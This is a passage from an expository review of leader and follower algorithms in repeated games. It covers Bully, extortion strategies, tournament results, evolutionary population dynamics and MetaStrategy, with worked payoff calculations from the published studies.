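When both players get identical payoffs, a follower's best response to any action also gives Bully the highest payoff available from that action. Bully picks the action that can lead to the highest payoff in the table, and the learner only has to find the matching action. Two Bullies would aim at the same outcome unless two outcomes tied for the highest payoff. Bouzy and Métivier add that learners reach a best response more easily in these games, which gives Bully more to gain.

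Bully's third place probably overstates its performance slightly. Another entrant, Optimistic, chooses the action with the highest possible payoff, which it receives only if the opponent plays the matching action. When both players have identical payoffs, Optimistic and Bully choose the same action, apart from ties, yet Optimistic came fifth.

When the players' payoffs are opposed, the follower's best response is the worst one for Bully. Bully therefore chooses the action with the highest worst-case payoff and plays it in every round. A player can often guarantee a higher payoff by randomizing among its actions, as in matching pennies. The minimax player, which does this, came third in this class of games.

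Most general games mix conflict and common interest, and Bully's seventh place in them falls between its other two results. Zawadzki and colleagues also found that performance depended on the kind of game. Determined was among the best algorithms in seven of their 13 kinds, including Grab the Dollar and War of Attrition, in which players compete for a prize and one profits if the other gives way. It was not among the best in dispersion games, which reward players for choosing different actions.

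Minimax's tenth place in Bouzy and Métivier's general games is not evidence about determined, which is a different algorithm. Bouzy and Métivier describe minimax as a synonym for "determined" in Zawadzki's 2005 thesis, but the definition that Zawadzki and colleagues give in 2008 contradicts this. Minimax protects its security level, so it swerves in chicken, while determined drives straight because it relies on the opponent to play its part in determined's favourite equilibrium.

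### What happens when weak players leave

Bouzy and Métivier first ran a tournament of 100 general games without eliminating any algorithms. Bully came ninth, ahead of the other three algorithms that never adapt. The researchers then recalculated the ranking from the same matches by repeatedly removing the lowest-ranked algorithm, subtracting what the others had earned against it, and ranking the rest again. Bully rose to seventh, overtaking Q-learning and a learner called Exp3.

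Including a random player can change whether Bully outscores a rival. Suppose Bully earns 4 against a learner and 0 against a random player, while the rival earns 3 and 2. The rival has the higher total, 5 to 4, but without the random player Bully is ahead, 4 to 3. Learners gain more than Bully from weak players that never adapt, because a learner can find the best response to them, while Bully can't influence how they play. This fits the 2004 results, in which fixed players earned little from each other.

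In their later tournaments, the researchers removed the last-placed algorithm when it had fallen far enough behind the next one, or when the ranking had not changed for a long time. The required gap shrank as the number of games grew. An algorithm's published average therefore covers only the opponents that were still present when it left. In the general games, Bully's average of 4.03 is higher than those of the algorithms in fourth, fifth and sixth place (3.88 to 3.97), but those algorithms stayed in longer, so their averages come from a smaller and stronger field.

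Removing opponents also gives more weight to any match between copies of the same algorithm. In a field of twelve that includes self-play, an algorithm's copy is one of its twelve opponents, but it would have been one of seven after Bully was removed from the general tournament.

Bully did worse when Bouzy and Métivier improved the learners. In one tournament, they added versions of three learners that gave more weight to recent rounds, and Bully came ninth of twelve. In another, they added versions that also remembered both players' last actions, and Bully came tenth. Neither result is strong evidence on its own, because Bully left after only five games in the first tournament and three in the second. But both suggest that a leader needs more than capable learners as opponents to do well. A better learner may respond well to Bully and still overtake it, because it can also reach profitable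 arrangements with other learners.

### Longer matches

Bully shared first place in the largest field of the four studies. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) tested 25 algorithms on the 144 two-action games, in matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. The field included Bully and a generalised form of tit-for-tat, which the researchers identify with Godfather. It also included S++, which switches between leading and following. The table gives each algorithm's rank at the three match lengths, shortest first.

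| Measure | S++ | Bully | Godfather | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all games and partners | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 11, 14, 22 | 17, 17, 7 |
| Share of partners against which it scored highest | 2, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 11, 15, 20 | 19, 19, 4 |
| Worst relative score | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 13, 20 | 11, 16, 23 | 17, 18, 7 |
| Use in an evolving population | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 3, 2 | 8, 8, 22 | 19, 18, 7 |
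| First elimination tournament | 1, 1, 2 | 6, 2, 1 | 10, 16, 21 | 19, 20, 7 |
| Second elimination tournament | 1, 1, 1 | 6, 3, 5 | 10, 15, 22 | 19, 18, 7 |

Bully's average improves relative to the others as matches get longer, probably because slow learners have more time to find the best response to its action. The games also suit Bully because they contain no ties, so a follower always has exactly one best response.

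Godfather drops from 11th to 22nd. Crandall and colleagues explain that it and several similar algorithms don't adapt effectively to their partner's behaviour. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bully doesn't adapt at all. Bully is easier to learn to respond to, because even a learner without memory can find the best response to a fixed action, whereas Littman and Stone's experiment showed that Godfather depends on learners that remember.

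As Bully's average rises, its rank on the worst-score measure falls from 7th to 20th. An algorithm that learns can recover from a bad start, and the start matters less and less over 50,000 rounds. Bully never recovers because it plays the same way throughout the match. The published ranking doesn't show which partner gave Bully its worst score. Another copy of Bully is an obvious candidate, since two Bullies playing chicken get the worst payoff in every round.

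Bully's high average also depends on partners that yield, such as S++. In chicken, S++ learns to give in to Bully, as MetaStrategy does. When two copies of S++ meet, they first try to bully each other, then switch to cooperation when that fails. Bully benefits from this flexibility, which also puts S++ ahead of Bully on most measures.

### What an average hides

Suppose Bully plays chicken in a tournament with ten of Littman and Stone's remembering learners, and each player also plays a copy of itself. Bully earns about 3.37 against each learner but only 1 against its copy, the worst outcome in the game, for an average of 3.16. Each learner earns about 2.87 against learners and 1.48 against Bully, for an average of 2.74, so Bully still wins the tournament.

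Clashes are even harder to see in average scores when the games vary. Two Bullies clash in 39 of the 144 two-action games, and in a field of 25, Bully meets its own copy in one match in 25, so only about 1 per cent of its matches are clashes with itself. In the 2008 tournament, at most 3.8 per cent of determined's results could have come from such clashes. Even if each clash had cut determined's payoff from 1 to 0, its overall average would have fallen by less than 0.04.

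A loss of that size can still change an algorithm's rank when scores are close. Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, mentions a comparison of 16 algorithms on random games in which the best and worst algorithms were only 0.07 apart. Ranks can exaggerate such small differences in average score.

Results also depend on which rounds are scored. In the 2004 and 2008 tournaments, only the last tenth of each match counted, so leaders weren't penalized for low payoffs while they waited for a learner to give way. Two Bullies that clash lose the same amount in every round, so leaving out the early rounds doesn't reduce their average loss per round.

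Each of these averages also gives every entrant equal weight, as if an algorithm were equally likely to meet Bully or a random player. Outside a tournament, the mix of opponents depends on which algorithms people use. A designer who picked Bully for its high average would be relying on other designers not to do the same.

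## Which mixes of leaders and followers reward leading?

A leader earns the most when its opponents are followers, and each additional leader makes a clash more likely. Leading can therefore be better than following when leaders are rare and worse when they are common. Four payoffs determine the proportion of leaders at which this changes.

### The break-even share

Suppose a share p of a large population leads, the rest follow, and players meet at random. Write LF for a leader's payoff against a follower and FF for a follower's payoff against another follower. Write FL for a follower's payoff against a leader and LL for a leader's payoff against another leader. The average payoffs are then

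leader: p · LL + (1 − p) · LF

follower: p · FL + (1 − p) · FF

They are equal when (1 − p)(LF − FF) = p(FL − LL), which gives the break-even share:

p* = (LF − FF) / [(LF − FF) + (FL − LL)]

A player gains LF − FF by leading instead of following when its opponent follows, and FL − LL by following instead of leading when its opponent leads.

In chicken, a leader gets 3.5 against a follower and 1 against another leader. A follower gets 1.5 against a leader, and two followers who settle into a lopsided equilibrium average 2.5. Leading therefore gains 1 point against a follower and loses 0.5 against a leader, so it does better than following as long as leaders make up less than 1/1.5, or two thirds, of opponents. This threshold is high because a player who clashes with a leader gets only half a point less than one who yields. If the followers are Littman and Stone's remembering learners, which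 get 2.868 against each other, leading gains only 0.632 against a follower and the threshold falls to 56 per cent.

In the duopoly with payoffs of 18, 16, 9 and 0, leading earns 2 more than following against a follower and 9 less against a leader. Leading therefore does better on average when leaders make up less than 2/11, or about 18 per cent, of opponents.

This explains why one Bully among ten remembering learners won the imaginary tournament in the previous section. Only 9 per cent of the players were leaders, far below 56 per cent.

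The large-population calculation needs a correction for small groups without self-play, because each leader then meets fewer leaders than each follower does. Suppose two leaders and one follower play chicken. Each leader plays the other leader and the follower and averages 2.25, while the follower plays only leaders and averages 1.5. In a large population, two thirds leading would be the break-even point, but here the leaders are well ahead. If the follower also led, all three would get 1.

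### When leading always pays, or never does

The formula gives a stable balance only if both differences are positive. The signs can combine in four ways.

| Leading against a follower | Leading against a leader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | Loses | Leading pays below p* |
| Gains | Gains | Leading always pays |
| Loses | Loses | Leading never pays |
| Loses | Gains | Leading pays above p* |

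In a population playing assurance, Bully does better than a memoryless learner whatever the mix of the two. Against a learner, Bully earns 2.85, while another learner earns 1.43. Against Bully, a second Bully earns 3, slightly more than the 2.95 a learner earns. A player choosing between the two algorithms should therefore choose Bully, even though the learner earns slightly more than Bully when the two meet.

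Leading with a single action is never an advantage in matching pennies. A leader that always plays the same action loses to a follower. Two followers tie on average, and so do two leaders if they play the game in both positions.

In assurance, Godfather may earn more than a memoryless learner only if enough of the other players are also Godfathers. It earned 1.387 against memoryless learners, which earned 1.431 against each other. Godfather plays tit-for-tat in this game, which keeps the two players' payoffs practically equal, so a learner also gets about 1.39 against Godfather. Two Godfathers get 3 each. The formula then gives a threshold of about 3 per cent Godfathers, above which leading earns more than following. This threshold depends on the gap of 0.044 between 1.431 and 1.387, which could be chance. Without that gap, Godfather would earn more at any share.

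### Where copying takes a population

Suppose players switch to whichever algorithm is earning more. In chicken, leaders earn more than followers as long as they make up less than two thirds of the population, so their share grows. Above two thirds, they earn less and their share shrinks. The population therefore moves towards two thirds leaders from either side.

When two thirds of the population are leaders, a leader averages 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 3.5 = 1.83, and a follower averages 2/3 · 1.5 + 1/3 · 2.5 = 1.83. Everyone would get 2.5 if all were followers, so even the leaders are worse off after leading spreads.

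The whole loss in average payoff comes from clashes, in which two leaders meet. A leader and a follower together earn 5, the same as two followers, so the follower loses whatever the leader gains. In a clash, each leader earns 1.5 less than a follower earns against another follower. The average payoff in the population is therefore 2.5 − 1.5p², where p is the share of leaders. When that share is at the break-even point, 4/9 of all matches are clashes. With remembering learners as the followers, the average falls from 2.87 to 2.10. In the duopoly it falls only from 16 to 14.73, because leaders are rarer and clashes make up about 3 per cent of all pairings.

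Biologists know this balance from the hawk-dove model. Two animals compete for something worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and a dove retreats if the other animal fights. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets nothing. On average, two doves get V/2 each and two hawks get (V − C)/2 each, where C is the loss from an injury. If C is greater than V, the formula gives V/C as the break-even share of hawks.

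The chicken payoffs fit the model exactly. Subtracting 1.5 from each gives 2, 1, 0 and −0.5, which are the hawk-dove payoffs for V = 2 and C = 3. The duopoly doesn't fit, because leading reduces total profit even when the other firm follows, from 32 for two followers to 27 for a leader and a follower.

The balance would be the same if, instead of a fixed group of hawks, every player led in a random two thirds of its matches. There would be just as many clashes, because independent random choices don't ensure that exactly one player leads.

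### Bully in an evolving population

In *Evolutionary Tournament-Based Comparison of Learning and Non-Learning Algorithms for Iterated Games*, Airiau, Saha and Sen (2007) examined what happens to Bully when players can change algorithms. They used 57 games with two actions per player, in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4 and no outcome is best for both. This excludes games like assurance, where Bully does well. Each of nine algorithms played every algorithm, including itself, in both positions. Each game lasted 1,000 rounds, and every round counted toward the score.

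Fictitious play won the round robin with an average of 3.014, and Bully came fifth with 2.939. Three other algorithms that adapt finished between them:

- Saby (3.003), the winner of a student competition, estimates how the opponent will respond to Saby's last move.
- BR (2.951) plays a best response to the opponent's last move.
- BRFP (2.949) assumes that the opponent uses fictitious play, and plays a best response to what that method would do next.

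The players below Bully were one that chooses a Nash equilibrium and keeps to it (2.906), a maximin player (2.768), a generalised tit-for-tat (2.751) and a random player (2.388). The order at the top depends on the set-up. Airiau, Sen and Saha's *Evolutionary Tournament-based Comparison of Learning and Non-learning Strategies for Iterated Games* reports an earlier version without Bully, which counted only the last 50 of the 100 rounds in each game. Saby won that version, and fictitious play came third.

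Bully outscored every other algorithm in their direct matches. Its lowest score was 2.696, against a copy of itself. The table applies the break-even formula to the published scores, as if the population contained only Bully and one other algorithm.

| Other algorithm | Bully earns against it | It earns against its copy | It earns against Bully | Break-even share of Bullies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
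| Random | 2.888 | 2.494 | 2.311 | Bully always pays |
| Maximin | 2.783 | 2.626 | 2.626 | Bully always pays |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.976 | 2.510 | 2.880 | 72% |
| BR | 3.116 | 2.901 | 3.081 | 36% |
| Fictitious play | 3.116 | 2.950 | 3.081 | 30% |
| Saby | 3.116 | 2.986 | 3.080 | 25% |
| Nash | 2.891 | 2.933 | 2.811 | Bully never pays |
| BRFP | 2.871 | 2.906 | 2.797 | Bully never pays |

Bully does equally well against BR, fictitious play and Saby, because all three find the best response to a fixed action. They differ in how well they do against copies of themselves. The better followers do against each other, the less a player gains by leading instead of following, and the fewer Bullies the population can contain before following becomes the better choice.

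BRFP learns, but it makes a poor follower because it predicts the opponent's move from its own past moves, without checking whether the opponent behaves that way. In chicken, if BRFP has mostly insisted so far, it predicts that the opponent will yield and keeps insisting, however often Bully does the same. Two Bullies make the same mistake with each other.

Across the 57 games, Bullies don't lower the average payoff as they do in chicken. Fictitious play earns 3.081 against Bully, more than the 2.950 it earns against a copy of itself. In a population of these two algorithms at the break-even share, everyone would average 2.99. Many of the games are less hostile than chicken, and a learner can respond to a fixed action more easily than to another learner that keeps changing. Over all the games, this advantage slightly outweighs the losses from clashes.

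Players that can't be led reduce Bully's advantage over fictitious play. Against a random player, Bully scores 2.888 and fictitious play scores 2.994. If random players permanently made up half the population and the rest chose between Bully and fictitious play, the break-even point would be about 5 per cent Bullies instead of 30. With more than about 61 per cent random players, even a single Bully would do worse than fictitious play.

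For the evolving populations, Airiau and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents that could change algorithms after each generation. They drew the agents' scores from the round-robin results instead of replaying every match. They compared three rules for choosing the next generation's algorithms:

- Under fitness-proportionate selection, the chance that an agent passes on its algorithm is proportional to its score.
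- Under tournament selection, an agent compares two others picked at random and tends to copy the one with the higher score. The larger the difference, the more likely it is to do so.
- A combined rule works like tournament selection, but agents with higher scores are more likely to be picked for comparison.

In the simulations, when fictitious play and BR were the only survivors, the population settled near the predicted break-even share of 65.6 per cent fictitious play, with small fluctuations. In a note, the researchers derive this share from the four payoffs and show that the population returns to it after a disturbance.

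Bully's survival depended on whether BRFP was present. In one experiment without BRFP, the population settled on a mixture of Saby and BR. When the researchers included a few Bullies in the starting population, Bully survived alongside both. The published scores imply a balance of roughly 70 per cent Saby, 25 per cent Bully and 5 per cent BR, at which each algorithm would average 3.01, compared with 2.99 without Bully.

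With all nine algorithms present, Bully at first spread as fast as Saby. It then declined because Bullies met each other more often and BR and fictitious play became rarer. BRFP grew faster as Bully shrank. Under all three selection rules, the population ended with about 58 per cent BRFP, 22 per cent fictitious play and 20 per cent Saby. The rules differed mainly in speed. The combined rule took about 200 generations, tournament selection about 300 and fitness-proportionate selection more than 1,200.

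Bully only just failed to survive. In the final mixture, a single Bully would average 2.974 and everyone else 2.979. When the researchers made agents choose an algorithm at random 1 per cent of the time, Bully was the most common of the algorithms that would otherwise have died out. Bully also beats BRFP in their matches, 2.871 to 2.797, but this doesn't help it, because agents decide what to copy by comparing the algorithms' averages, and a narrow win over BRFP adds little to Bully's average.

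An algorithm can also spread by exploiting others and decline once they are gone. Airiau, Saha and Sen, in *Dynamics of strategy distribution in iterated games*, started one population with 1,000 random agents, 1,000 tit-for-tat agents, 1,000 maximin agents and one BR agent. Maximin spread first, displacing random and tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat had been keeping BR from spreading, so once it disappeared, BR took over from maximin. Success in the previous section's elimination tournaments also depended on which algorithms were left.

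### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

Bully can't lead a follower to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and Godfather can do so only by offering equal payoffs. In *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found a kind of leader that gets the opponent to cooperate and keeps most of the gain.

Call the amount by which a player's average payoff exceeds the mutual-defection payoff its surplus. An extortioner chooses a factor χ greater than 1 and plays so that its own surplus is χ times the opponent's. If s_X is the extortioner's average payoff, s_Y the opponent's and P the payoff for mutual defection, then

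s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

whatever the opponent does. The extortioner needs to remember only the previous round. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a factor of 3, one such extortioner works as follows.

| Previous round | Extortioner's surplus | Opponent's surplus | First minus 3 × second | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
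| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) gives a short proof that such a rule works. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the extortioner's next move differs from its last, on average, by 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. Over a long match these changes average zero, because a value that stays between 0 and 1 can't keep rising or falling. The fourth column therefore also averages zero, so the extortioner's surplus is three times the opponent's.

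The opponent can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. It does best by always cooperating, which gives it 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. A higher factor brings the extortioner closer to 4.33, the same limit that Collina and colleagues' leader approaches, but leaves the opponent with barely more than 1 and little reason to cooperate. Press and Dyson also simulated an opponent that repeatedly made small changes to improve its own score against an extortioner with a factor of 5. In every run they tried, the opponent ended up giving the extortioner the maximum, but they had no proof that this always happens.

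Two extortioners can't both get their way. Let a and b be their surpluses and χ and ψ their factors, both greater than 1. Then

a = χb and b = ψa, so a = χψa.

Since χψ is greater than 1, a must be 0, and so must b. Both get the mutual-defection payoff.

Extortioners and unconditional cooperators therefore have payoffs in the same order as in chicken: 3.73, 3, 1.91 and 1. With an extortion factor of 3, the break-even share of extortioners is 4/9. Learners that would otherwise defect make better targets. Littman and Stone's learners earned about 1.2 each in this game. If an extortioner could teach such learners to cooperate fully, they would get 1.91 against it, and the break-even share would rise to about 74 per cent. This figure is optimistic because a learner that explores at random or has no memory may never discover that cooperating earns it more.

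Extortion also requires a long enough match. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, studied matches that may end after any round. They derived how likely another round must be for a player to enforce a given relation between the players' payoffs, in games including the prisoner's dilemma and hawk-dove. They also proved that a player can enforce any enforceable relation using only the opponent's last move and the probabilities it used to choose its own, so a longer memory doesn't help. Tit-for-tat's equal payoffs are not enforceable in these matches, because a match may end before tit-for-tat can respond to a defection.

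### Winning matches and losing tournaments

With the usual payoffs, an extortioner never scores less than its opponent, but this doesn't make it a strong tournament player. The *overview of strategies* in the documentation for the Axelrod software library lists the entrants in a 2012 tournament by Stewart and Plotkin, which included classics such as tit-for-tat and two players that enforce a relation between the payoffs. One was an extortioner with a factor of 2. The other was a generous player, which ensured that whenever the players fell short of the mutual-cooperation payoff, its own shortfall was twice its opponent's. The generous player got the highest total score. The extortioner won more matches than anyone except the player that always defects, but its total score was lower than the generous player's.

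*Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) found the same split in a tournament of 176 strategies, with 200 rounds per match and 50,000 repetitions. An extortioner with a factor of 4 typically won 151 of its 175 matches but was not among the 15 highest scorers. The highest scorer, trained on a varied field, typically won only 48. None of the top 15 by score was in the top 15 by wins. Tit-for-tat never won a match, because it can only draw or fall behind.

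Most of these opponents follow fixed rules, so an extortioner can't teach them to cooperate. It ends up in long runs of mutual defection, where both players score badly and it is only slightly ahead. The best players in the 2017 tournament retaliated quickly and never defected first. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) measures how closely a player's behaviour resembles extortion in each match of a tournament with 204 entrants. The top performers extorted weak opponents, against whom leading was profitable, and cooperated with strong ones.

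### Extortion within one population

Hilbe and colleagues placed extortioners in populations whose members imitate players with higher scores and occasionally try another strategy. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3, so each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. The extortioners' main rival was win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise.

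Extortioners were never the most common type, but they helped cooperation get started. Win-stay, lose-shift loses half a point per round in a population of defectors because it keeps returning to cooperation. Extortioners earn the same as defectors there, so they can become common by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift can then spread, because it earns a little against extortioners and 2 points per round against its own kind. Tit-for-tat was slightly better than extortioners at getting cooperation started.

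When the researchers allowed every strategy that remembers one round, selection favoured extortioners only in very small populations, of up to about ten players with their settings. They illustrate the reason with an extortioner that uses a factor of 100. When it plays against win-stay, lose-shift, it gets 1.13 and its opponent gets 0.01. Two of these extortioners get 0 each when they play each other, while two win-stay, lose-shift players get 2 each.

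| Population | Average for win-stay, lose-shift | Average for extortioners |
|---|---|---|
| Very large, 40 per cent win-stay, lose-shift | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Two win-stay, lose-shift players and three extortioners | 0.51 | 0.57 |

This is the same effect as in the three-player chicken example. In a group of five, a win-stay, lose-shift player has only one partner of its own kind, while each extortioner has two opponents to exploit. When the researchers also let each player play against itself, the extortioners lost most of this advantage.

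Adami and Hintze also found that players of this type don't prevail in large populations. Hilbe and colleagues report that this result held in both calculations and simulations, with the usual payoffs and a population of 1,024. Adami and Hintze then considered extortioners that carry a tag and spare anyone with the same tag. These players would avoid clashes with each other, but tagging fails if others can fake the tag.

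Generosity does better than extortion in large populations. Hilbe and colleagues note that generous players like those that won the 2012 tournament do as well as win-stay, lose-shift. Generous players enforce a relation as firmly as extortioners do, but two of them get the full payoff from mutual cooperation, so they can become common without harming each other.

### Two separate populations

The break-even share applies to a single population in which anyone can meet anyone. If buyers meet only sellers, or hosts only parasites, leaders in the same group never clash with each other, and the balance in chicken becomes unstable. Suppose slightly more than two thirds of group A lead. Members of group B then do better by following. As the number of leaders in B falls, the advantage of leading in A grows. Eventually everyone in A leads and gets 3.5, everyone in B follows and gets 1.5, and there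 are no clashes.

Which group ends up leading depends on the starting point and on how fast each group changes. If nearly everyone in both groups leads at first, the group that changes faster is the first to stop leading and ends up following. If nearly everyone follows at first, the faster group ends up leading.

In the prisoner's dilemma, extortioners in one group can bring the other group to cooperate fully, but they then have a short-term incentive to defect. With the usual payoffs, defecting against an unconditional cooperator earns 5, while extortion earns 3.73. If the extortioners switch to defection, the cooperators disappear and both groups end up defecting, so the extortioners' success lasts only if they change strategy slowly.

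Hilbe and colleagues simulated this with 40 hosts, each with its own population of 20 symbionts, organisms that live in or on a host. Everyone cooperated at the start. When hosts and symbionts evolved at the same speed, both groups moved towards constant defection. When symbionts evolved 200 times faster, they first gained by cooperating less. In the long run, the hosts became extortioners and the symbionts went back to cooperating. The hosts ended up with more than the 2 points per round that mutual cooperation gives, and their surplus was more than ten times that of the symbionts.

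Biologists call this the Red King effect, in which the side that evolves more slowly gets the larger share. A slow host gives its symbionts time to adapt fully to its behaviour. If that behaviour rewards cooperation, the symbionts that cooperate multiply, and the host benefits before it changes again. The host's slowness thus has the same effect as a deliberate commitment. The effect doesn't always occur, since the faster group wins from some starting points in the simple chicken example. The published graphs for hosts and symbionts show two typical runs, so we can't tell from them how often the outcome differs.

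### Opponents that refuse

Everything so far assumes that the extortioner stays fixed and the other player adapts. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed the roles and looked for fixed strategies against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands. They called these strategies "unbending". Examples include generous strategies and the strategy win-stay, lose-shift. To maximise its payoff against an unbending player, an extortioner has to lower its extortion factor towards 1, which means an equal split.

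The generous player from the 2012 tournament, for example, keeps its own shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 at twice the opponent's: 3 − s_Y = 2(3 − s_X). The extortioner enforces s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1). Both equations must hold when the two meet, so each value of χ allows only one pair of payoffs.

| Extortioner's factor | Extortioner gets | Generous player gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal split) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
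| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |

The extortioner still scores more than its opponent, but every increase in its extortion factor lowers its own payoff. The generous player is also a leader here, since it follows a fixed rule and relies on the other side to adapt. If neither adapts, they clash, though more mildly than two extortioners, who would get 1 each.

Refusing to give in lowers a player's payoff if the extortioner never changes. Against a fixed factor of 3, a player that gives in and always cooperates gets 1.91, while the generous player gets only 1.40. Press and Dyson had already pointed out that resistance can work only if the extortioner is still monitoring its opponent's play and able to lower its demand. Chen and Fu's result applies to extortioners that adjust their factor, and it doesn't show that an opponent can make a fixed one adjust.

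The payoffs also matter. An extortioner can't earn less than its opponent under the usual payoffs, but Chen and Fu show that it can if a lone defector and the cooperator it exploits together earn less than two players who both defect. The players' averages can then fall below the mutual-defection payoff, and the factor that multiplies the extortioner's gains also multiplies its losses. For example, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −3, an extortioner can do worse than win-stay, lose-shift.

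People often refuse to give in to extortion, but not always. Chen and Fu cite experiments in which fixed extortionate programs outscored their human opponents but got much less cooperation from them, apparently because people cared about fairness. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, an extortionate program earned more than a generous one when the games were long and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. One possible reason is that people see little point in punishing a program they don't expect to change.

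## How can an algorithm decide when to lead and when to yield?

An algorithm that always leads will clash with other leaders, and one that always follows will miss the gains from leading other followers. Because designers rarely know which opponents an algorithm will meet, several algorithms start by leading, check whether the opponent gives way, and then choose whether to lead or follow.

### MetaStrategy

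Powers and Shoham built MetaStrategy from BullyMixed, the maximin player, and a version of fictitious play. The description below uses Zawadzki and colleagues' settings for matches of 100,000 rounds, with payoffs between 0 and 1.

1. For the first 10,000 rounds, MetaStrategy plays BullyMixed.
2. For the next 80,000 rounds, it compares its average payoff over the last 1,000 rounds with what BullyMixed would earn from a perfect follower. In any round in which the average is more than 0.01 short, it gives up bullying with a probability of 0.00005 and switches to a best response to the opponent's record so far.
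3. After round 90,000, it settles on a role. If the opponent's mix of actions in the last 10,000 rounds is close to its mix in the first 10,000, MetaStrategy treats the opponent as fixed and plays a best response to its whole record. If the opponent has changed and bullying is paying, MetaStrategy keeps bullying. Otherwise it plays a best response to the last 1,000 rounds, which it updates every round.
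4. From then on, it compares its average payoff with its security level every 1,000 rounds. If the average is more than 0.01 below that level, it plays maximin for the next 1,000 rounds.

Powers and Shoham wanted an algorithm that earns close to the best possible payoff against opponents that choose their actions with fixed probabilities, and that never averages much below its security level. Against its own copy, it should earn at least what a player gets in its least favourable equilibrium, ignoring any equilibrium that is worse for both players than another. They state a theorem that their algorithm, MetaStrategy, meets all three requirements, but omit the proof because of its length. Halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many rounds.

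### Two copies of MetaStrategy

In one version of chicken, if one player insists and the other yields, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. Both get 2 if both yield and 0 if both insist. Two copies of MetaStrategy playing this game insist for the first 10,000 rounds and get nothing. After that, each gives way with a probability of 0.00005 per round, so the chance that at least one does is about 0.0001 per round. On average, one copy gives way after about 10,000 more rounds.

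Call that copy A. Copy B now gets 4 in every round, but its average over the last 1,000 rounds still includes earlier clashes. The average needs about 990 rounds to recover, and the chance that B also yields before then is 1 − 0.99995⁹⁹⁰, or just under 5 per cent. If B doesn't yield, the roles last for the rest of the match. At round 90,000, A detects that B has always insisted, so A keeps yielding, while B detects that A has changed and that bullying works.

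This works because each copy gives way at random. If both gave way after a fixed number of bad rounds, they would do so together and neither would become the leader. In the few matches in which both copies do give way, each detects at round 90,000 that the other has changed and has recently been yielding. Both then start insisting again, and only the safety check limits the damage. The chance that neither copy gives way in 80,000 rounds is about 1 in 3,000. In that case, each treats the other as fixed, and both yield for the rest of the match.

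Some games go less smoothly than chicken. In the 2008 tournament, Zawadzki and colleagues' version of MetaStrategy did worse against its copy than against other opponents. The test for fixed opponents may be part of the reason. Zawadzki and colleagues followed Powers and Shoham's published instructions for measuring the difference between early and late play, but Powers and Shoham's own program measured it differently.

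Two copies of MetaStrategy playing chicken clash for about a fifth of a 100,000-round match. The 2008 tournament didn't count this loss because it scored only the last 10,000 rounds, which begin just as MetaStrategy settles on a role.

MetaStrategy always yields to a fixed Bully eventually. It insists for 10,000 rounds and then yields after about 20,000 more on average. In about 2 per cent of matches it is still insisting at round 90,000, but then it identifies Bully as fixed and yields.

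### Teach first, then follow

Knobbout and Vreeswijk turned this order of play into a general criterion for algorithms that combine a teaching strategy with a following strategy. Each strategy has a set of opponents against which its average payoff must come within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm teaches first, and switches to following if teaching doesn't bring the expected payoff. They call δ a "measure of stubbornness" because a smaller δ means the algorithm must be more certain that teaching has failed before it stops teaching.

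A self-teachable algorithm has a teaching strategy and a following strategy that can each handle the other as an opponent. If one copy keeps teaching while the other keeps following, each therefore comes close to the best payoff available against the other, and the pair converges to a Nash equilibrium. Teaching must also guarantee a payoff at least as high as following does.

Their own algorithm teaches with a cautious version of Bully. If the follower has several equally good responses, this version assumes the follower will choose the one that is worst for the teacher. The algorithm decides how long to teach from an estimate of how fast the opponent learns and from the ratio

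κ = follower's loss from a wrong response / teacher's loss from that response

In Littman and Stone's version of chicken, a follower that refuses to yield to Bully loses 0.5 and lowers Bully's payoff by 2.5, so κ, the ratio of these losses, is 0.2. For Bully to average within 0.1 of its target, the follower must come within 0.02 of its own best payoff. A follower that loses little by resisting may take a long time to learn, so the teacher has to wait longer.

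If teaching fails, the algorithm switches permanently to AWESOME, a method by Conitzer and Sandholm that plays a precomputed equilibrium and switches to a best response if the opponent's strategy turns out to be fixed. When two copies of the algorithm try to teach each other in chicken, they both insist until their time runs out and then switch to AWESOME. Zawadzki and colleagues explain that copies of AWESOME converge to an equilibrium without negotiating because each starts with the same precomputed one. If two teachers already share a target, as in assurance, they can go on teaching and still get the payoff they expect.

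The guarantee for two copies requires each to use a small enough ε, but one copy may be more stubborn than the other. A designer could gain by making one copy much more stubborn, because the standard copy would stop teaching first and AWESOME would then play a best response to the stubborn copy's fixed action. Other designers would then have reason to make their own copies more stubborn, and the clashes would get longer.

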